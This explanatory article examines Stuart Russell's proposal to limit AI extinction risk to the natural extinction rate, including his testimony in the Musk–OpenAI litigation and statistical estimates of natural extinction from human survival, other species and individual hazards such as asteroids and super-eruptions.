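# Natural Extinction Rates as a Limit on Tolerable AI Extinction Risk

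## The proposal and where its numbers come from

The natural extinction rate is the chance per year that humanity dies out from causes humans did not create, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. Estimates vary widely, but all are small. Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence propose that nobody should build or run a powerful AI system whose yearly risk of wiping out humanity exceeds this rate.

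The clearest statement of the idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. He was an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit into a profit-making business. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, a questioner asked Russell whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything people do. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his reply. Russell said people need confidence that AI's risk is "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids and similar hazards, and that the human race would accept a range "closer to 1 in 100 million per year"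 as reasonable.

Russell combined two claims there. The asteroid comparison is a claim about how dangerous the world already is, and an astronomer could in principle correct it. The claim about what the human race would accept is about people's attitudes, which evidence about asteroid impacts can't establish. Russell cited no survey or vote to support it in the quoted exchange. People might refuse a man-made risk as large as the natural one, or they might accept a larger one in return for cures and wealth.

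Russell admitted that he had no good number for the risk from AI, which he called very difficult to quantify, partly because researchers do not understand how the systems work. He mentioned that the economist Daron Acemoglu talks of a 25 percent risk, said he did not know where Acemoglu got the figure, and placed several leading researchers and chief executives in the same range. His argument holds even if these guesses are much too high. If the experts have overstated the danger a thousandfold, a 10 percent chance of extinction is really 1 in 10,000. Spread over ten years, that is 1 in 100,000 a year, still a thousand times Russell's ceiling.

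### The rule and its terms

Stated plainly, the rule is that AI's annual extinction probability must not exceed the natural rate. For short, call it the natural-rate limit.

Extinction here means the death of every living human. A war or plague that brought down every government and left ten million survivors would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction.

The annual extinction probability is the chance that humanity goes extinct within a given year. If it is *p* each year, the chance of extinction within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *n* times *p* as long as the result is small. A risk of 1 in a million per year is therefore about 1 in 10,000 per century. Sources switch between yearly and hundred-year figures, and a reader who misses the switch will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

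The natural rate covers all natural causes, so the risk from asteroids is only part of it. The limit applies to the risk that AI adds. If that risk were exactly at the limit, AI and nature together would pose twice the extinction risk that nature poses alone.

The last term, tolerable risk, comes from the regulation of dangerous industries. A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation distinguishes such risks from those too small to need further attention, and uses a number for each. For a member of the public, a chance of death from accidents at a nuclear site above 1 in 10,000 per year is ordinarily intolerable. Below 1 in a million per year, the regulator has little reason to press for further reductions. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further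 reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

These British levels concern the death of one person, and it would be a mistake to apply them to extinction. If each of the world's eight billion people ran a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year, about 800,000 would die annually and humanity would survive. If there were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone died at once, each person's risk and the average number of deaths per year would be the same, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk could not distinguish the two cases. But in the second case, nearly every year would pass without a death, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1 in 100.

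### From reactor meltdown to extinction

Russell has also reached 1 in 100 million by starting from nuclear power instead of asteroids. In Damian Whitworth's newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, published the same month as the testimony, Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

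The argument is sensible in outline. Society has already decided how much risk of a nuclear disaster it will accept, and extinction is much worse, so the permitted chance of extinction should be much lower. But the result depends on how much lower, and Russell divides by ten to a hundred without explaining why. Dividing in proportion to the number of deaths would give a very different limit. Extinction would kill about eight million times as many people as a meltdown that kills a thousand, so the limit would be roughly 1 in 80 trillion per year. Hardly anyone would propose that as a rule, but it shows that the factor of ten to a hundred is a judgement, and that the resulting limit's agreement with the asteroid figure does not independently confirm it.

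Russell has also given different figures for the meltdown risk he starts from. *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a column by Tanit Koch, reports that at a Munich conference in January 2026 he put it at 1 in a million per year, ten times the figure in the interview. Dividing that by a factor of ten to a hundred gives a limit between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. The strictest limit from the Munich figure is therefore the loosest one from the interview figure. Russell does not specify in either account whether he means one reactor or all of them. About four hundred reactors operate worldwide, so the answer changes the starting point by a factor of about four hundred.

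Russell has also applied the 1 in 100 million figure to losing control of an AI system, meaning that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. In a statement for the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades the leading AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Russell asked for proof that companies can bring the annual risk of "control loss" down to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Losing control could lead to extinction, and Russell plainly fears that it would, but because it might not, a limit on losing control is stricter than the same limit on extinction. If one loss of control in ten ended in extinction, a cap of 1 in 100 million on losing control would hold extinction to 1 in a billion. In the Munich talk, too, Russell wanted developers to show that the risk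 of losing control was below a set threshold, but then gave the 1 in 100 million as an extinction risk, "like an asteroid" in Koch's account.

Russell's statements about how far AI now exceeds the limit vary in the same way. He told Whitworth that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. If the lower figure is paired with his limit of 1 in 100 million and the higher with his limit of 1 in a billion, both imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. In Munich he said the risk was 10 million times too high, which results from dividing the 1 in 10 that some chief executives acknowledge by 1 in 100 million. But chief executives who give a 10 percent chance of disaster usually mean the chance over the whole course of the technology, which should not be divided by a yearly limit. Spreading the 10 percent over a decade would cut the excess to about a million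 times the limit. The companies would still be far over it, but the discrepancy shows how loosely people handle these figures even when they are arguing for precision.

In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell named a stricter standard than any of these. He argued that rules work only if obeying them is bound to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be zero ("null"). Taken literally, that is incompatible with 1 in 100 million, and no engineer could demonstrate it. He was probably speaking loosely and meant a very small risk. When the interviewer objected that countries do not insist on zero risk from weapons, Russell agreed. He also proposed "behavioral red lines", which do not require a probability. These are things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without human permission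 or advising terrorists on biological weapons. His reason was that "safe" is hard to define for a system with countless uses, whereas it is easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to.

### What the figures stand for

Three yearly figures recur in discussions of the natural-rate limit. Each has more than one meaning, so two people can quote the same number and mean different things.

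| Figure per year | What people use it for | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that British regulators will normally tolerate as one person's risk of death from a nuclear site; also the rough size of a cautious upper bound on the natural extinction rate | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | The level below which British regulators treat one person's risk of death as needing little attention; Russell's meltdown figure in Munich; also near some totals for all natural extinction hazards | About 1 in 10,000 |
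| 1 in 100 million | Russell's limit for extinction, and at times for losing control of AI; also near some estimates of the extinction risk from asteroids alone | About 1 in a million |

The 1 in 10,000 in the table is an upper bound that researchers estimate from how long humans have already survived. The true natural rate is very unlikely to exceed it and may be far lower. Adopting this figure as the limit means choosing the highest natural rate that the evidence allows, while adopting 1 in 100 million means choosing roughly the contribution of a single hazard. Someone could fairly claim to follow the natural-rate limit with either figure, but the first permits 10,000 times as much AI risk as the second.

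### Who has taken it up

The rule is mainly Russell's, and no government, standards body or AI company appears to have adopted it. In an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he urged governments to look at the risks and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which suggests they had not yet done so.

International risk management standards call for an organisation to choose its criteria early, including how much risk it will accept, and later to compare its findings with them. The natural-rate limit would be one such criterion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most existing AI standards predate today's general-purpose systems and address narrow ones, and that the field has changed too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. A standards committee would struggle to set any numerical limit under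 those conditions, let alone one this small. The large AI companies have based their safety frameworks on what a system can do, and those frameworks include no yearly probability of extinction.

Outside graders don't think the companies are near the goal either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that existential safety was the weakest category across the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index. The institute has long pushed for aggressive action on these dangers and Russell sits on its panel, so the grade is a judgement by people who already leaned towards his view.

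### The trial

Russell never put his comparison to the jury in Musk's case. OpenAI asked the court to exclude him, and its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, responded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell put the existential risk from AGI at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, and that this estimate had no scientific basis. Over the decade, that compounds to between 10 and 26 percent, almost exactly the range of the industry leaders' guesses. Musk's lawyers gave no figure of their own and told the judge that Russell had cited those leaders only to show that a risk existed.

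On 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that Russell could testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to press on regardless. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them, because Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the quoted extinction probabilities as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. She also found that, so far as the opinion rested on those numbers, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

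Musk's lawyer Steven Molo took this to cover only numbers. The Mendocino Voice reported that on 30 April he argued Russell could still mention the risk without quantifying it, but the judge refused and barred Russell from discussing any catastrophic or extinction event. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her reason: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The case concerned a charitable trust, though she said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI's harm to humanity.

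Her rulings do not affect the natural-rate limit, because the probabilities at issue in March were estimates of the danger from AI, not from asteroids. They do show a difficulty in enforcing the limit, since Russell was willing to defend a ceiling under oath but would not vouch for any of the estimates he compared with it.

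## Estimating the natural rate from how long humans have survived

Adding up the known natural hazards leaves out any that are still unknown. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead asked how high the total natural extinction rate could be, given that humans have already lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes wiped out a species like ours every few thousand years on average, humans would almost certainly have disappeared long ago. This method doesn't require a list of hazards, because humans have survived whatever natural dangers they faced.

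### The survival model

Suppose humanity faces the same small extinction rate, *m*, every year. The chance of lasting at least *t* years is e^(−*mt*), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in 200,000 per year, the chance of lasting at least 200,000 years is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per year, that chance is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

A constant rate is a simplification, but studies of how long many kinds of organism survive suggest that it is a good approximation. If the rate varied, the same calculation still gives an upper limit on its average over the period.

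To turn survival into a ceiling, the authors measured how well each candidate rate explains the record compared with a very low reference rate, 1 in 100 million per year. This is the relative likelihood. At the reference rate, humans had a 99.8 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the relative likelihood of any higher rate is practically the same as e^(−*mt*). The next step is to choose a relative likelihood below which a rate looks implausible, and solve for *m*. With a cut-off of 0.1 and a record of 200,000 years:

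e^(−200,000*m*) = 0.1, so *m* = ln(10) / 200,000 = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

That is about 1 in 87,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity's survival would be less than a tenth as likely as at a rate close to zero. A stricter cut-off of one in a million replaces ln(10) with ln(1,000,000), which is 13.8, and raises the ceiling to about 1 in 14,000. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost guaranteed to be below this figure and likely to be below 1 in 87,000.

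The ceiling also depends on when the record starts, and a record ten times as long makes the ceiling ten times lower. Fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. A find in Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its braincase may be more primitive. The record could also start when the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, or when the genus *Homo* appeared.

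| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling at relative likelihood 0.1 | Ceiling at relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

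The highest ceiling in the table is about sixty times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from two choices: the date from which to count human survival and how unlikely a rate must be before it is rejected. The 1 in 870,000 figure combines the longest record with the weaker cut-off. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, repeats this figure.

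The estimate based on the age of the genus *Homo* deserves less trust than the others. *Homo* has survived for 2 million years, but several of its species, including *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, died out in that time. A genus can outlast most of its species, so its age is weak evidence of how long any one species is likely to survive.

### Ceilings and best guesses

Every figure in the table is an upper bound. A rate of 1 in a billion would fit the record slightly better than any rate in the table, and a rate of zero would fit best because it makes survival certain. Long survival can therefore rule out high rates but can't distinguish between low ones, which matters a good deal if the upper bound is used to set how much AI risk to tolerate.

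A relative likelihood of 0.1 also doesn't mean there is a 10 percent probability that the true rate is above the ceiling. That probability depends on how plausible the various rates seemed before considering the evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) points out that someone who strongly expected high rates beforehand could still believe the rate is above the ceiling after seeing the evidence.

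The starting view makes a large difference even without such extreme expectations, and the fossil record does not settle which starting view is right. If all rates seem equally plausible at the outset, 200,000 years of survival leave a 10 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000. If instead each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 seems equally plausible, the chance of exceeding that rate falls to about 0.6 percent, and the true rate is as likely to be below 1 in 6 million as above it.

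Doctors face the same problem when a new drug has caused no serious reactions so far. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives the example of 167 patients with no reactions. Under the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983, one can be 95 percent confident that the true chance of a reaction is at most 3/167, or 1.8 percent. The rule uses 3 because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Applied to 200,000 years without extinction, it gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 per year. But a doctor choosing between the new drug and an old one would hardly want to assume either the worst case of 1.8 percent or the best-fitting value of zero.

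Seth Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a formula that gives a single figure between those extremes. For a record of *n* periods without a failure, the probability of failure per period is

*P* = 1 / (3*n*)

With *n* = 200,000 years, *P* is 1 in 600,000, or about 2 in a million per year. At that rate, humans had a 72 percent chance of surviving as long as they have, so their survival would not be surprising. This rate is about seven times lower than the 1 in 87,000 ceiling and about forty times lower than 1 in 14,000. Baum considers these differences unimportant for his purposes, because all three are very low probabilities based on the same 200,000 years.

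The 3 in Baum's formula is partly a convention. He takes it from Bailey (1997), in *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data*, and notes that Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, use 2.5 in a similar formula, which gives exactly 2 in a million. Mehdi Razzaghi also attributes to Bailey another estimator, the annual rate at which surviving the whole period would have had an even chance. For 200,000 years that is 1 in 290,000, about twice Baum's figure.

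Formulas of this kind use only the length of the record. Baum applies his formula to nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, and gets about 4 in 1,000 per year. The result is high because 77 years is a short time, and the formula includes nothing about the physics or politics of nuclear weapons.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Only a species that survived can look back on its history, and this observation selection effect could make the past look safer than it was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that we can't infer from Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers always live in places that have escaped them. If intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to evolve, every intelligent species will find that its planet has lasted at least that long, however dangerous the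 universe is.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by looking at when Earth formed. If catastrophes that destroy whole planets, such as a collapse of empty space itself, were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce observers before disaster struck. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, at 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. This limit doesn't cover an eruption or a disease that killed humans but left the planet intact.

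*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the bias with a supervolcano. Suppose a huge eruption has an even chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of twenty possible histories, ten have an eruption, and humans survive in only one of those ten. People are therefore alive in eleven histories, only one of which had an eruption. The survivors would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it was 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The underestimate grows as the eruption gets deadlier. *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

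If this is right, it could undermine the survival ceilings, since they depend on extinction not having happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the bias could move the ceilings. They defined "observerhood" as the point at which a species can collect and analyse reliable data on its own survival, for instance by dating fossils. They then recalculated the relative likelihoods using only histories in which observers appeared before extinction. The result depends on how long observers take to appear, so they tried four models of that timing.

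In the simplest model, observerhood arises from a single chance event, equally likely in every year, such as a mutation that made language possible. If the event takes 20,000 years on average, the strictest ceiling rises only from 6.9 to 7.3 in 100,000 per year. (The paper gives the matching yearly rate as 2 in 10,000, which would mean an average wait of 5,000 years, but its ceilings fit a wait of 20,000.) The effect is largest as the average wait grows without limit, when the relative likelihood approaches (1 + *mt*) e^(−*mt*). Even then, both ceilings less than double, from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 52,000.

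The limit exists because, when the extinction rate is high, the species that become observers usually do so quickly. If the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and species would take a million years on average to become observers if they survived, nearly all of them die out first. The few that succeed typically do so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists find a history about that long. Human scientists have found a history of 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if the extinction rate were that high.

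In a third model, observers become more likely to appear as time passes, perhaps because populations grow. In a fourth, they appear only after several steps in sequence, such as tools, then language, then writing. With slight acceleration or a couple of steps, the result is much the same, and in the paper's example a typical surviving species sees about 2,000 years of history. But the bias grows with steeper acceleration or more steps, because early observers become practically impossible. For an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 to be compatible with a record of about 200,000 years, the acceleration must be so steep that observers have less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

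The fourth model assumes that observers appear after a fixed time, *τ*. The relative likelihood is then e^(−*m*(*t* − *τ*)), so only the years after *τ* count as evidence. If *τ* were 190,000 years, that would leave 10,000 years, and the ceiling would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. If *τ* were the full 200,000 years, the record would contain no information about the extinction rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find extinction on a fixed timetable implausible. They calculate that, at a hypothetical extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 1 in 200 million. The correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Their *Author Correction*, published in December 2019, changed only the acknowledgements.

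Correcting the mistake strengthens the argument. A critic who attributes the survival record to luck that rare should also allow for the chance that observers appear early. To defend the high extinction rate, the critic has to claim that the odds against early observers were even longer than hundreds of millions to one. The paper calls that degree of confidence excessive, and the corrected figure requires even more of it.

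They also offer archaeological evidence that human development did not follow a strict timetable. Modern behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so some groups may have reached this stage more than 100,000 years before others. This is reasonable evidence about art and tools, but weaker evidence about the later step to science, which is the one that matters for observerhood. Climate might also have imposed a timetable. Baum notes that the warm period which began about 10,000 years ago may have been crucial for the rise of civilisation, and that only one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, falls within the 200,000-year record. Even so, that earlier period gave humans a chance to become observers sooner.

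Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary. He imagines a Martian named Jill, whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. She sees that humans have lasted a long time and have learned to study their past, and she reasonably concludes that their extinction rate is low. A human knows everything relevant that Jill knows, plus the fact "I am a human", which has no bearing on that rate.

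Thomas supports this with a calculation that uses the full evidence, which is that humans have survived 200,000 years and became observers within that time. For any extinction rate *m*, the probability of this evidence is the chance of becoming observers within 200,000 years, given survival, multiplied by e^(−*mt*). The first factor doesn't depend on *m*, so it cancels when comparing rates and leaves the original, uncorrected formula. This holds in all four models, including the one with a fixed timetable. In Thomas's view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues went wrong by taking the appearance of observers as given and asking only what the length of the record added. The appearance of observers is already evidence against a high rate, because at a high rate humans would probably have died out first.

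Thomas admits that his argument depends on how a person's own existence should count as evidence, which is disputed. For example, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about heart disease from the fact that none of them died of it, since anyone who had would not be in the group. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Tegmark and Bostrom in effect treat observers like the first group, who were picked because they were old. Thomas holds that humanity's survival is informative like the second group's, though he grants that neither comparison fits exactly.

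The dispute matters little for the 200,000-year ceilings. If Thomas is right, they need no correction, and if he is wrong, they change by less than a factor of two unless observers appear on a nearly fixed schedule. The 1 in 870,000 figure is less secure, because the 2019 paper applied its selection models to the 200,000-year record but not to the 2 million years of *Homo*.

### Checks against other species

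One way to avoid the selection problem is to look at species whose extinction would not have stopped anyone from doing science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their upper limits on the natural human extinction rate with fossil and genetic evidence from such species. The table gives the main results as yearly rates.

| Evidence | Approximate extinction rate per year |
|---|---|
| Mammals, highest median estimate from fossils | 1 in 560,000 |
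| Mammals of the last 66 million years, from fossils | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Primates, from genetic family trees | 1 in 2.8 million to 1 in 4.6 million |
| Mammals, from genetic family trees | 1 in 43 million |
| Hominins, from a median lifespan of 970,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Mass extinctions, 18 in 541 million years | 1 in 30 million |

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives. The median span of a hominin species in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after researchers allow for gaps. Half of all species die out by the median lifespan, so a constant extinction rate would be ln(2) / 970,000 per year, the figure in the table. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. This rate isn't purely natural, since modern humans probably drove some of their relatives to extinction.

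All of these rates fall well below 1 in 87,000, so they support the ceilings from the 200,000-year record. The paper that derives these ceilings treats the mammal rates as generally consistent with its upper bound, but the highest of them is above the genus-based ceiling of 1 in 870,000. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a vertebrate background rate that is also above it, at 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year for each species. Either the genus-based ceiling is too low for a typical mammal, or humans are safer than a typical mammal. The second is quite possible, because humans live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous, all of which protect a species. However, their large bodies and slow reproduction are sometimes associated with higher risk.

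Mass extinctions provide a weaker test of the upper bound. They can show that one class of disaster does not push the extinction rate above it, but most extinct species died out between mass extinctions, so the frequency of mass extinctions alone can't be used to estimate the total rate. The paper's list of how often large asteroid impacts, eruptions and exploding stars occur has the same limitation and belongs with the estimates for individual hazards.

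Unlike human survival time, comparison with other species gives estimates of the natural extinction rate as well as upper limits. Most of the fossil estimates lie between about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in a few million per year. Baum's 1 in 600,000 falls within that range, though his formula uses no information about other species. A single estimate near 1 in a million would be defensible on this evidence. Russell's 1 in 100 million is a hundred times lower and needs other evidence to support it.

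### Risks that have grown

The survival ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. If a risk has fallen, perhaps because people now live on every continent, the ceiling remains valid and the present rate may be far below it. If a risk has risen, a long record can hide the increase. For example, a hazard that first appeared 1,000 years ago could have carried an extinction risk of about 1 in 430 per year since then and still passed the test at a relative likelihood of 0.1, because the safe years before it lower the average.

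Human activity could raise a natural risk in this way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a disease that would once have killed off one isolated group but can now spread around the world by air. They also show that the ceiling still limits how large the risk from such a disease could plausibly be. For its extinction risk to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under the most cautious ceiling, or by at least 870 under the lowest one. If modern conditions more than double a risk, most of it comes from human activity, so it is doubtful whether it still belongs in the natural rate.

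Baum thinks this limitation undermines the method for nearly every natural hazard. In his view, civilisation has changed the effects of disasters so much that we cannot infer the present danger from 200,000 years of survival, and can only estimate it by studying each hazard as it is now.

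## Estimating the natural rate hazard by hazard

Baum's alternative, studying each hazard as it is now, takes two numbers per hazard. One is the chance that the event happens in a given year. The other is its conditional extinction probability, the chance that the event kills everyone if it happens. Multiplying them gives the yearly extinction risk from that hazard, and adding up the hazards gives a total:

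natural rate ≈ *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + *f*₃*q*₃ + …

Here *f* is the yearly chance of the event and *q* is the chance that the event would cause extinction if it happened. If asteroids of a certain size strike once every 6 million years on average, and half of those strikes would kill everyone, they add 1 in 12 million to the yearly extinction risk. Adding the risks from different hazards is accurate enough because two such events almost never happen in the same year.

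Geologists and astronomers can estimate *f* from craters, old lava, ash layers and the behaviour of distant stars. Estimating *q* is much harder, since no event has ever killed every human. Researchers rely on climate models, on how people and animals fared in earlier disasters, and on judgement. Because *q* is so hard to estimate and the sum leaves out unknown hazards, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not use the sum to find the natural rate. They compared event frequencies with the upper limits they had derived from humanity's survival, but only as a check.

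### If every catastrophe were fatal

Their frequencies are still enough for a rough total. The table below assumes the worst case, in which *q* is 1 for every event. A flood basalt is an outpouring of lava that can last hundreds of thousands of years. A gamma-ray burst is a short, intense beam of radiation from a dying or colliding star, and a supernova is the explosion of a star. The table uses Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for vacuum collapse, the destruction of empty space itself.

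| Event | Average interval | Yearly extinction risk if always fatal | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | 16.7 in 100 million | 78% |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 3.1 in 100 million | 15% |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1.0 in 100 million | 5% |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.6 in 100 million | 3% |
| Vacuum collapse | Over 1 billion years | Under 0.1 in 100 million | Under 1% |
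| **Total** | | **21.5 in 100 million, or 1 in 4.7 million** | |

This total is about a fifth of the lowest survival ceiling, 1 in 870,000, and about twenty times Russell's 1 in 100 million. Since *q* can't exceed 1, these five hazards add at most this much if the frequencies are right, and almost certainly less.

Asteroids dominate the total, so it matters how large an asteroid has to be to kill everyone. Some researchers argue that an asteroid 1 km across would not cause even a global catastrophe. Toon and colleagues estimated in 1997 that impacts throwing up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about every 15 million years. Asteroids 10 km across, the size of the one that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs, arrive about every 100 million years according to Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids*. Jean-Marc Salotti of the University of Bordeaux puts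 the probability of an impact by an asteroid 100 km across in the next billion years at between 0.03 and 0.3, or about one every 3 billion to 33 billion years.

| Smallest asteroid that kills everyone | Average interval | Total for all five hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 490,000 |
| 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 4.7 million |
| Large enough to disrupt photosynthesis | 15 million years | 1 in 8.7 million |
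| 10 km | 100 million years | 1 in 17 million |
| 100 km | 3 to 33 billion years | 1 in 21 million |

Flood basalts make up most of the total in the last row. Geologists link several of them to mass extinctions, but a flood basalt probably would not kill every human. The lava flows for so long that thousands of generations would have time to move or adapt, whereas an asteroid would leave people only months.

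The stellar figures are also uncertain, but they matter less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a 2004 paper by Melott and colleagues for their interval of 170 million years between gamma-ray bursts. Baum uses the same paper for a yearly probability of 3 in a billion, or one burst every 330 million years. Using Baum's figure would change the total by little more than 1 percent. Baum thinks stellar explosions are the only natural hazard that present-day civilisation would have no hope of surviving, so a *q* of 1 may be about right for them.

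### Super-eruptions

The sum above leaves out explosive super-eruptions, which eject more than about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often they happen. The first, from 2004, is one every 1.1 million years. The second, by Rougier and colleagues in 2018, is one every 17,000 years, with a plausible range from about 5,000 to 48,000. Volcanic sulphur preserved in ice cores suggests an interval of about 15,000 years, although that figure is based on only three eruptions.

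The geological record favours the newer estimate. Baum notes that besides Toba, in Indonesia, three eruptions in the last 100,000 years reached or slightly exceeded the super-eruption threshold: Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. That makes four in 100,000 years, or one every 25,000 years. Four would be extremely unlikely if the rate were one every 1.1 million years, so the older estimate is either too low or covers only larger eruptions.

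If each of these eruptions killed everyone, the newer frequency would mean an extinction risk of 1 in 17,000 per year. That is well above the 1 in 87,000 survival ceiling but slightly below the 2019 paper's loosest ceiling, 1 in 14,000, although the paper describes it as higher.

Super-eruptions would add substantially to the natural rate even if few of them caused extinction. If 1 in 100 did, they would add a risk of 1 in 1.7 million per year, nearly three times that of the five hazards in the table combined. If only 1 in 270 did, they would match the table's total.

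We can't tell from the survival record whether the chance is that high. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 super-eruptions in 200,000 years. If each had a chance *q* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 12 is (1 − *q*)^12, which falls to a tenth when *q* is about 17 percent. The test that gives the 1 in 87,000 ceiling therefore rules out only values of *q* above about 17 percent. The genus *Homo* has lived through about 118 super-eruptions, which lowers the limit to about 2 percent. That is still several times higher than 1 in 270, and the genus is weaker evidence.

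### What happened after Toba

Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago and ejected roughly ten times the minimum mass for a super-eruption. It was the most severe eruption of the last 2 million years, so it offers the best evidence about how dangerous such events are. The fact that humans survived it proves little. Even if a Toba-sized eruption had an 89 percent chance of killing everyone, humans would have had an 11 percent chance of surviving, which is too high for the same test to rule out that level of risk. How close humans came to dying out matters much more.

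In 1998 Stanley Ambrose proposed that humans came very close to extinction after the Toba eruption. Genetic evidence suggested that the human population had once shrunk to a small number, and he attributed this to a volcanic winter that followed the eruption. Robock and colleagues later used a climate model to simulate the eruption's effects and found global cooling of 8 to 17 °C, which would have been devastating.

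Later evidence points to a milder event. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and archaeologists found that people at a site in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Other researchers found signs that hominins survived in India, much nearer the volcano. In 2021 Black and colleagues ran new climate simulations and found cooling of less than 4 °C in the parts of Africa where humans lived. *Summary of The Precipice* gives the range of published estimates as 0.8 to 18 °C, with the best estimates around 1 to 2 °C.

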